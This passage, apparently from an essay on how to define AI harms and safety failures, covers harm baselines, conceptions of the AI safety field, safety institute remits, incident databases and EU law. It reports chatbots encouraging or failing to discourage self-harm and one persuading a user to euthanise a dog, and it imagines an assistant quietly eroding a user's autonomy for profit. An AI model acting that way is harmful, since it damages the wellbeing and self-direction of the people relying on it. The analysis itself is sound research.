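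Hanna responds by distinguishing a harmful feature of an event from its overall effect. The heart attack is harmful in one respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive Batman of the rest of his life. It isn't harmful overall unless it was more painful than the cannonball would have been. Hanna makes an exception for free choices to handle a case in which an angry man chokes a philosopher but would otherwise have dismembered him. The choking shouldn't count as a benefit, so Hanna compares it with a world in which the man doesn't try to hurt anyone. Similarly, a company that considered an even more manipulative design couldn't use that design as the baseline for judging the one it released.

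### Choosing the baseline

Most of these replies change the comparison, so critics can fairly ask who chooses it. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever is asking. They point out that nobody can say whether a medicine is effective without saying what it is more effective than, and they think the same is true of harm. Beckers and colleagues also expect reasonable people to choose different defaults, and consider it an advantage that their definition shows where people disagree.

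Their example of a self-driving car shows that the verdict depends on which options are considered. The car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, but the manufacturer's rules allow a driver ten seconds to take over. The car therefore doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and swerves into a safety fence, which injures him. If the only other option was to do nothing, which would have hurt Bob much worse, Beckers and colleagues say that the car harmed him but didn't "strictly" harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says that he could have steered clear if the car had warned him. If a warning is included as an option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. A manufacturer that lists only the options it programmed will therefore tend to get a favourable verdict.

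There are several rules for choosing the baseline, but none is neutral. Some philosophers use what is statistically normal. Cohen describes a boater who turns away from a woman drowning in a lake. The boater sets back her interests if the baseline is the normal state of being safe on dry land, but not if it is the state in which he found her. Another rule compares the person's outcome with the best one anyone could have given them. By that rule even treatment 1 is harmful, because some patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2.

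Feinberg suggests a different rule in the case of a negligent doctor who improves a patient's condition, but by less than she should have. He says that she harmed the patient, and admits that this requires comparing what she did with what she ought to have done. The philosopher Joseph Raz goes further, saying that harm gets its specific meaning "from the moral theory within which it is embedded" (quoted in Tahzib, *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*).

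This duty-based rule fits Tom's case best because it explains why a careless design could harm him even though he is better off than he was without an adviser. But under this rule, nobody can use harm to work out what AI companies owe their users, because they need to know what the companies owe before they can identify the harm. A definition of safety failure as harm therefore depends on a view about developers' duties, even if it doesn't state one.

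### Harm in many small steps

So far each harm has come from one action with a noticeable effect. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit described a harm caused by many actions, none of which has a noticeable effect alone. As the writer Julian Sanchez retells it, a thousand torturers each turn a switch that causes agony to one of a thousand victims. In a second version, each torturer turns a dial that raises the current to all thousand victims by an amount too small for any of them to feel, but together the dials cause just as much suffering. Parfit thought the torturers in the second version act just as wrongly, because each takes part in a set of acts that together cause the agony.

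Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objects that this assumes an easy way to divide responsibility for the total among the individual acts, and that Parfit relies on unrealistic examples. Others argue that each act has a small effect, or a small chance of a large one. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that the philosopher Julia Nefsky is sceptical of this reply. Someone who knows how a system works may be confident that one more contribution is nowhere near enough to trigger a change, whatever the average effect.

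Small losses can also add up within one life. Suppose each week of living by her score lowers Mara's welfare by 0.1 points. She wouldn't notice that, but over three years, or 156 weeks, it comes to 15.6 points. The comparative formula can handle this if the small losses are real and somebody adds them up. It fails if welfare consists only of what a person can feel, because each week's loss is then zero. Hanna's minimum size also misses the weekly losses. If the minimum is one point, no single week harms Mara, although the three years do.

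A week-by-week comparison might not show even a 0.1-point difference. If the assistant had skipped one week's score, the next week's score would probably have brought Mara back to the same habits, so the missing week would have made no difference. This is pre-emption again, with the assistant's own later advice in place of the cannonball. It helps to treat the weeks as a group of events that are harmful together, because they can then count as a harm even if no single week does.

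Mara's case is easier than Parfit's in one way, because a single company runs her assistant, whereas his torturers are a thousand separate people. One can treat the assistant's three years of scoring as one action and compare her life with what it would have been if the company had never scored her. The choice of starting point still matters. If the company compares each new version of the assistant only with the previous one, every update may look harmless while the total harm keeps growing. And if her score, her calendar and her social media feed came from different companies, each could say that its part made no noticeable difference.

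When the small losses fall on many people, measuring the total harm also requires a way to combine them. If a feed causes a million users to lose 0.1 points each, the total loss is 100,000 points, the same as 2,000 people losing 50 points each. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probability, isn't always right. Someone who cares most about the worst-off would address the 50-point losses first, but might still want the feed's harm recorded.

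## Which harms belong to AI safety

People who agree that a social media feed harms its users can still disagree about whether this is a matter for AI safety. Some would leave it to public health or consumer protection and reserve the term "AI safety" for disasters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini address this dispute. They ask which research belongs to the field rather than which events are failures, but the answers are linked. If AI safety is the effort to prevent a certain kind of harm, a safety failure is presumably an instance of that harm.

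### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, which says that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. It doesn't matter how large the harm is or whether anyone intended it. Because the definition mentions development, it also covers harms from making a system, such as the exploitation of data labellers.

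The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety entirely or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. Many of the field's institutions describe the field this way. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, says it exists above all because powerful misaligned AIs may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced.

Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project counts only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. A proposal to license powerful models wouldn't count, no matter how much harm it prevented, because licensing isn't an engineering method.

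Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but follow one of the narrower conceptions in practice. They therefore ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They say a good concept should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together and should help reduce the harms that AI causes.

Their argument about unity starts from what safety researchers do. Most technical researchers experiment on existing models, and their methods work for small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. A field restricted to future catastrophes would have to separate research on these two problems. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, which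 is central to the field. Any conception broader than theirs would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, leaving nothing to unite the field.

This is a good argument against dividing research on hate speech from research on bomb-making instructions, but it shows only a fairly loose connection between them. Brake engineers, traffic police and scientists who study exhaust fumes all try to reduce harm from cars, but few people would say they work in one field.

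To show that their conception would also reduce the most harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three versions of the research community. In the first, funders rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The second automatically gives lower priority to projects on present or smaller harms, and the third to projects that don't use engineering methods. They conclude that any other way of setting priorities is likely to reduce less harm than ranking projects by harm reduction.

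It adds two practical worries about the Catastrophic Conception. Researchers who study today's models would have to argue that their results apply to future ones, and only those who already accept the conception would bother to do so. AI companies could also talk about safety while resisting rules that address present harms.

### Does a narrower field reduce less harm?

Part of this argument is almost mathematically certain. If two funders both judge projects correctly, the one who can choose from all projects will do at least as well as the one who can choose from only some of them.

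Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. One would fix a biased lending tool and would certainly prevent 100 units of harm. The other would lower the probability of a disaster that would cause 1,000,000 units of harm by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units on average. The funder should choose the disaster project, even without a rule favouring catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give essentially this reply to people who fear that a broadly defined field would neglect catastrophes. Work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still be funded whenever it deserved to be.

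But suppose the funder wrongly thinks the disaster project lowers the probability of a catastrophe by only 0.001 percentage points. The project then seems to prevent just 10 units of harm, so the funder chooses the lending tool and prevents 900 fewer units than it could have. A funder who had to work on catastrophes would have prevented more harm.

Such a rule helps only if people tend to undervalue work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, for a different purpose, that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. Funders may well prefer projects whose results they can check, and so might undervalue work on catastrophes. But people can also overvalue such work, because multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss can make almost any project look worthwhile. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes won't come out ahead if funders rank it on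 merit.

The argument also depends on the assumption that harms excluded from a field get lower priority. Cardiologists don't treat cancer, but cancer patients are no worse off, because oncologists treat them. Similarly, if AI ethics researchers have enough money and influence to reduce bias, a narrow AI safety field needn't increase total harm. It does so only if the label "AI safety" attracts money and political attention that the excluded research then misses. That is plausible today, but it depends on institutions, which can change. The argument therefore gives reason to expect a narrower field to reduce less harm, which is all the paper claims, but doesn't show that it must.

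### Separate names for separate problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, wanted different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks use it to lend fairly. He told Albergotti (2024), in an interview for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation long concerned with extinction risks, similarly suggested that people worried about deepfakes should just say "deepfakes".

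Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept separate names, since a broad field can have named branches. But they would deny that the important differences between problems are those between catastrophes and everything else.

Albergotti also thinks a broad term would overload institutions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects American workers from physical harm, and he asks readers to imagine it also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. This is a good reason to divide the work among several agencies, but a weaker reason to restrict the word, because governments have separate agencies for food, aircraft and workplaces and describe all of their work as safety.

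His political argument is stronger. If AI safety includes disputes about whether an image generator shows enough ethnic diversity, people who dislike that debate may also turn against work on preventing biological weapons. When the American government renamed its safety institute in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of "censorship and regulations", which suggests the worry was reasonable.

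Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the term "AI safety" had always covered many issues and that some people now wanted to narrow it. This contradicts Albergotti's account, in which a small group used the term for catastrophic risks for most of a decade and others widened it later.

### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for example, bullying meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It later came to include milder cases, such as unintentional or one-off acts, and new kinds of case, such as adults shunning a colleague at work. Haslam calls the first change vertical creep and the second horizontal creep.

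Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the concept of safety has widened both vertically, to less severe harms, and horizontally, to new kinds of harm. In safety engineering, as in ISO/IEC's definition, safety usually covers only harm to health, property and the environment. They argue that AI safety has widened vertically by including effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, whereas engineers traditionally dealt with death, injury and severe psychological damage. They argue that it has widened horizontally by including existential risks and systemic injustices such as discrimination.

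So on this account, the extinction risks that Yudkowsky wants to keep separate are also concept creep. Fearnley and Habli argue that existential risk is more than death on the largest possible scale, because discussions of it also cover the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value, which engineers never used to consider. Someone who started from Albergotti's history would instead say that bias was the later addition. As with harm, what counts as creep depends on the baseline, and knowing that a word's meaning has widened doesn't settle how wide it should be.

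Fearnley and Habli identify several drawbacks of the change, though they don't say whether it is good overall. A field that has to prevent every bad outcome may have too much to do, and "safety" may become too vague to be useful. Researchers have also split into factions, partly because some who work on safe systems don't want to be associated with movements such as effective altruism and longtermism. If people confuse safety with other good properties, a company can present a model that is only more capable as a safer one, which critics call safetywashing.

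A broad definition of safety also has benefits. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" could mean many things, developers writing a safety case have to state which harms they considered and who would bear the remaining risk. They may also notice how different risks combine. Listing the harms in the definition would avoid most of the vagueness, but the people responsible for them all could still have too much to do.

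### Including psychological harms but not systemic ones

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that adds psychological harms to the traditional physical ones but excludes systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, which affect whole communities or institutions. It cites social media as a precedent. After studies linked social media to depression and addiction, Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defined harm as "physical or psychological".

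Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harms mainly for a practical reason. To assess the risk of abusive messages from a chatbot, safety engineers could draw a bow-tie diagram. The message goes in the middle, with its causes on the left, such as poor monitoring by the developer, and its consequences on the right, such as a distressed user. The engineers then add measures between the causes and the message to prevent it, such as testing the chatbot with hostile prompts, and measures between the message and its consequences to limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot. Fearnley and colleagues think this approach can't handle the erosion of democracy, because that erosion takes years, depends on politics and culture, and doesn't show up in tests of a model's output.

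This is a good reason for engineers not to certify that a chatbot is harmless to democracy. But engineers can measure more as their methods improve. Fearnley and colleagues themselves note that safety engineers learned to assess environmental damage by working with outside specialists. Their argument excludes systemic harms from AI safety only if we define AI safety as whatever safety engineers can currently do, which is close to the Engineering Conception.

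The line between psychological and systemic harms is also hard to draw. One example from Fearnley and colleagues is Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with British patients. If Dora handles all the simple cases, clinicians are left with the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. Fearnley and colleagues classify burnout as a psychological harm, but in this case it would develop slowly and indirectly, and would depend on how the hospital organises its work, much like the systemic harms they exclude.

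Mara's case falls between the two categories. Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and deliberately set the threshold low enough to include frustration. Mara isn't suffering, and says she is satisfied. Her case is closer to a loss of mental autonomy, which they list among the systemic harms, although hers comes from one product and affects one person.

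### Power and the right to decide

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Safety Conception has limits, although it seems broad enough to include almost anything. They say that questions about power and legitimacy, roughly who gets to decide and by what right, "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". They say much the same about algorithmic recourse, a field that studies how to explain a decision to the person it went against. A bank might tell someone that it would have approved their loan if they had earned £2,000 more. The explanation may help them challenge the decision, but the researchers who design such explanations don't necessarily aim to reduce future harm.

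Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini's introduction lists "private concentration of power and resources" among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety. The two statements can be reconciled. A company without competitors can cause harm by raising prices or ignoring complaints, and research on preventing this would be AI safety research. Whether the company should have so much power, even if it uses that power well, would be a question for political philosophy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also allow a project to belong to more than one field.

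The difficulty with this answer is that it makes the ability to challenge a system valuable only as a way to prevent other harms. Suppose nobody can appeal against the bank's model. Adding an appeals process would count as AI safety if the model made many mistakes, because appeals would reduce harm, but not if appeals would correct nothing. Many applicants would object to having no say even in that second case.

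Versions 2 and 3 of Mara's story raise the same difficulty. Suppose she would never have tried to challenge a score or leave. Her life then goes the same way in both versions, and the only difference is that in version 3 she couldn't have succeeded if she had tried. One could call this a harm by arguing that people have an interest in controlling their own affairs, as property owners do in the case of trespass. But then at least some questions of power are questions of harm, and the field is broader than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest. If people have no such interest, AI safety has no reason to treat the two versions differently.

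The paper adds in a footnote that AI safety research takes for granted which outcomes are harmful and that someone can measure them. Philosophical work that questions these assumptions often falls outside the field. A dispute about whether the assistant has harmed Mara would therefore be largely outside AI safety, and safety researchers would have to get the answer from somebody else. If they get it from the company that runs the assistant, Mara cannot challenge the score or the company's view that it does her no harm.

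### Where public bodies draw the line

The countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but Bengio and colleagues, a group of more than 100 experts, had full control of the content. The 2026 edition sorts risks into three categories:

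- **Malicious use** covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** include unreliable performance and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** include disruption to labour markets and threats to human autonomy. Inside Privacy summarises this category as broader societal harms from widespread deployment.

These categories depend more on how a harm comes about than on its size, so similar harms can fall into different categories. Bengio and colleagues classify the use of AI to manipulate a person as malicious use, but a person's gradual loss of autonomy to a popular product as a systemic risk. Version 4 of Mara's story, where the managers foresee the change in her and profit from it, could arguably go in either category. Unlike Fearnley and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues treat threats to autonomy as a matter for AI safety.

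Britain's AI Safety Institute also started with a remit well beyond catastrophes. Fearnley and Habli quote its early description of "future societal harms", which included psychological impacts, manipulation, influence on democracy and systemic discrimination.

When the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that had called for a broad definition of AI safety, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

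Ten days after the announcement, the technology secretary explained the new remit in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. A narrow safety institute needn't lead to more harm if such programmes work. But neither the letter nor the press release mentions psychological impacts or manipulation, so it is unclear who, if anyone, took these over. Kyle did keep one risk in the remit that isn't a conventional security threat, which is that "the models themselves" could cause harm, as well as the people who misuse them.

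The American institute changed more. According to Albergotti, its mandate in early 2024 ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Its evaluations of national security risks would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also told it to look for backdoors in foreign systems and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

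This remit doesn't match any of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's conceptions. It doesn't list bias or autonomy. It includes some potential catastrophes, but the word "demonstrable" seems to favour dangers that evaluators can already show over those that future systems might pose.

The centre has since changed its name again. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre is now called CAISSI, but its tasks are almost the same as in June 2025, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. An accord that AI companies signed at the White House that month covers similar dangers. It includes safeguards against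 cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to systems, but also monitoring of models' alignment, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

CAISSI's recent work fits its remit. With the company Scale AI, it developed a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had both uses. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. However, NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on CAISSI's draft guide to evaluating uplift, which is how much a model adds to what its user could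 do without it.

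## What incident databases count

Under any definition of AI safety, someone has to decide which events to record. Three public collections do most of this recording. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports automatically. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accept reports from the public, and their editors review entries by hand.

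### Three definitions

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definition. Experts and officials took more than 18 months to agree on it, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the other two definitions.

| | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
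| Must harm have happened? | Yes. Potential harm is a "hazard" | No. Near harm counts, and an allegation is enough | No. Potential harm counts |
| Which harms? | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Harm to people, property or the environment | Any harm, if the event is a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| What must the AI have done? | Its development, use or malfunction led to the harm, directly or indirectly | It is "implicated" | Not stated |
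| Is a series of events enough? | Yes, and so is a "circumstance" | The definition mentions only an event | No. The event must be sudden, and must become public |

The differences in the first row affect how the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which went to spam, is classified. The AI Incident Database could record it as a near harm, and AIAAIC could record it as a potential harm. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, something that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda explicitly put near misses in this category. They also include features of a system's design or training, so a hazard can exist before anything has happened.

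The OECD's categories of harm cover more than their names suggest. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, hate speech and disinformation as breaches of rights, and damage to a company's reputation as harm to property. They don't mention a person's ability to decide for themselves. Mara isn't distressed, so to count her case as an incident, someone would have to argue that it violated her rights. Calling it a hazard doesn't avoid the problem, because a hazard has to threaten one of the same harms.

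An event can count under the OECD's definition even if nothing malfunctions. The Chinese censorship software qualifies, for example, because its use arguably violates people's right to free expression. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose a form for recording how the AI was involved. The options are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, human error, breach of the law, and a single category for "overreliance and intentional misuse". Mara's case fits best under overreliance, which the form describes as a user depending too much on the AI and neglecting proper oversight. That puts the responsibility on her, even in version 4, where the company foresaw the change and profited from it.

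The OECD's phrase "event, circumstance or series of events" can cover slow harms, and Perset and Aranda say that small incidents can add up to a serious one. They also list reversibility and cumulative effects among the dimensions of harm that a reporting scheme might cover. The 29 criteria on the 2025 form include neither, so the form has no specific question to distinguish version 2 of Mara's case, where she can leave freely, from version 3, where she can't undo what has happened.

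### Tangible and intangible harm

The AI Incident Database also hosts a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Sidhu and colleagues write that the framework separates tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It separately classifies harm by whether it has occurred or may yet occur.

Whether a harm is tangible and whether it has occurred are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A car with faulty brakes rolling towards an empty crossing threatens a tangible harm that hasn't occurred. If Mara's assistant has harmed her, the harm is probably intangible, but it has already occurred, so it would be a mistake to treat her case as only a hazard.

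CSET's framework can record such a case without settling how serious it is. However, Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the database's classification schemes to every entry.

### From a news story to a labelled incident

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged the three collections in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) and published the instructions they used, so readers can follow a report through the process. For example, in November 2021, Greek-language news articles reported that Meta was still using AI-driven advertising systems to collect data from users under 18, despite promising to limit targeting. Advocacy groups had investigated the practice. The OECD's monitor picked up the coverage and produced a short English record.

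The researchers first joined records that shared a news link or a database number. If neither of the hand-edited databases covered an event, they used a language model to screen the OECD's summary of it. They instructed the model to keep an event only if the summary reported harm that had occurred and that AI had contributed to, and the Meta report was kept.

Next, to find duplicates, software grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and the model decided which described the same incident. It was instructed to keep records separate if the match was uncertain, because a wrong merge would erase an incident, while a missed one would leave a duplicate. Finally, the model classified the report as a compromise of privacy, with a group of people as the victims and Meta as both provider and user of the system. It had to quote the record or its articles to support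 every label.

A slow change in someone's values would probably never get this far, because there would be no news story. The Meta report also concerned a continuing practice, but campaigners had investigated it and journalists had a finding to publish. Mara has no complaint, and in version 1 she doesn't know about the score. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

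Even if a journalist wrote about people who arrange their lives around an assistant's score and say they are happy, the screening model could reasonably reject the report, because it is told to keep only reports of actual harm. Merging would be less of a problem, since the instructions treat one continuous episode as one incident.

The last step has a suitable category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", and a rule for dating harms that build up gradually. The classification scheme can therefore describe what happened to Mara, but a case like hers is unlikely to reach that step.

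### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies disclose the kinds of harm that the databases record. American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They could compare incidents with disclosures in 1,901 cases, where a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and their classifications closely matched a human coder's on samples of each.

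In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, or half, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. In 845, it disclosed the risk both before and after. In 99, it disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in seven, including the Meta case, it disclosed the risk beforehand but not in the next filing.

The gap between kinds of harm was much larger. Companies disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power. To check whether this was chance, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. In the shuffled data, companies would have disclosed the risk for 29% of the social harms, compared with the 1% they actually disclosed.

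Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies disclose harms in their filings when someone can make them pay for those harms. This fits the pattern, but they observed disclosures and not costs, so they can't rule out that companies concealed expensive risks. If they are right, the company in version 4 of Mara's story would have little to tell its investors, because the change in her is profitable and she isn't going to sue.

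The overall figure of 50% is less certain than the gap. If any mention of an AI harm in a company's filings counted as disclosure, the undisclosed share would fall to 26%. But the matching is already generous, since a vague sentence about flawed algorithms can count as disclosing a specific kind of failure. The undisclosed share also fell over time, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though it hardly fell for social harms.

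The sample also underrepresents malicious use, which makes up 43% of the databases' 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the sample's 1,901. This is mostly because nobody can connect a scammer's deepfake to a listed company. The sample leaves out private companies too, including OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about what listed companies disclose, but little about how often AI harms people.

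### Who the recorded incidents harm

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied a different sample, all 499 incidents in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC where generative AI was at fault. Two researchers read the reports and recorded up to two harms per incident, who suffered them, and any contributing failures.

Most incidents (301) involved a failure in how people used the system, while 118 involved a failure in its development and 112 in its design. An incident could involve more than one of these. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 cases, many of them deepfakes. Most of the people harmed were third parties, including executives whose voices fraudsters had copied and people who found their faces in pornography.

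These victims hadn't agreed to anything, so the records contain little information about harm to people who chose to use a system. Li and colleagues mention Velázquez and colleagues' earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents, in which the vast majority of victims were the system's users. That study covered AI in general, so the difference may come from generative AI, but the two teams also used different methods.

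Autonomy was the most frequent category of harm, with 178 cases, but few resembled Mara's. Of these, 108 were impersonation or identity theft, 69 were losses of copyright or similar rights, and one was a loss of agency. The researchers also found one case of overreliance and one of addiction.

This doesn't show that such harms are rare, because Li and colleagues warn that harms without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in either database. They also chose not to speculate about long-term effects when they coded the reports. The counts include possible harm as well as actual harm, because the researchers assumed the worst when a report didn't say whether anyone had been harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong.

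### How much the counts miss

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked at conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

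Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the number of such failures from usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how well its models respond. Assuming that other chatbots were similar, the team arrived at about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Most of these presumably didn't lead to an injury, and the assumption about other chatbots is a large one. Even so, the databases record only a tiny and unusually severe part of the problem.

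The estimate also shows why a rising count doesn't necessarily mean that AI is getting more dangerous. The number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number that went badly also grew, but their share fell from 60% to about a third.

### Should near misses count?

The case for recording precursors is strongest where a single accident could be catastrophic, because recording only accidents would start too late to help prevent the first one. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. In each, the worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months. According to Ortega, American incident schemes in the other three sectors include near misses or early signs of harm. Sidhu and colleagues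 find that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Ortega proposes that before releasing a frontier model, developers write a safety case arguing that it doesn't threaten national security. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that document, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. For example, if a developer claimed that its model can't help an amateur find and exploit security flaws, and an amateur did so with the model's help, that would be an incident even if the amateur did no damage.

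One objection is that there would be far too many reports. Aircraft rarely come close to colliding, and when they do, it is clear which accident they avoided. Chatbots hold vast numbers of conversations, and almost any bad answer could plausibly hurt someone. If each failure in the self-harm estimate had required a report, investigators would have received about 11,000 a day in 2025, from one country and for one kind of hazard. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies' automated monitors already produce so many alerts that sorting them is a burden. They also ask where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether the same failure in many conversations is one incident or many.

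This is a good objection to treating every near miss like an accident, but there are other ways to record them. The OECD puts hazards in a separate category so that they don't inflate the count of incidents. Ortega's test excludes anything that doesn't bear on a claim about national security. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. With both, regulators could require reports of the most serious precursors and invite reports of the rest. For very common failures, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from providers instead of individual reports.

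Rates would also suit Mara's case better than individual reports. No single week of hers looks like a near miss, but her provider could measure how many users still overrule their score after one year and after three. A steady fall would be a warning that news stories could not provide. Under Ortega's approach, extended beyond national security, the fall would count as an incident if the provider had claimed that its users keep making their own decisions. The managers in version 4 would have good reason not to make that claim.

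## What the law counts

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that define AI incidents and require some companies to report them. Legislators have more reason to be narrow and exact than people who maintain incident databases, because a company that misjudges a legal definition can be fined, whereas including a doubtful case in a database does little harm. The EU's definition covers several kinds of harm, including harm to a single person, while the two American laws are mainly about catastrophes involving the most powerful models.

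### The EU's "serious incident"

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that results in one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would interpret each of them:

- Death or serious harm to a person's health. This includes injuries that put someone in hospital, and psychological illness that stops them functioning from day to day.
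- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace.
- Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.
- Serious harm to property or the environment. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

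The definition has no minimum number of victims, so the hospitalization of one person is enough. The Act doesn't set a minimum scale for breaches of rights either, but the Commission would require reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale". The Act's wording closely follows the OECD's definition of a serious incident, but leaves out harm to communities and the phrase "series of events".

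"Indirectly" covers harm that happens through somebody else's decision. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the harm. The Commission counts harm that would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the incident. It excludes harm that results from users' unexpected mistakes, but includes harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. In version 4 of Mara's story, the managers had good reason to expect her to rely on the score.

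They could still argue that there was no incident. The Act doesn't define the word, and the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Under that description, the designers' intentions matter, although the list of harms seemed to make them irrelevant. But the Commission doesn't apply the description consistently. One of its examples is a system that rations electricity using a stand-in for household income, and so keeps cutting off poor areas. If the designers chose that stand-in on purpose, the system is performing as planned.

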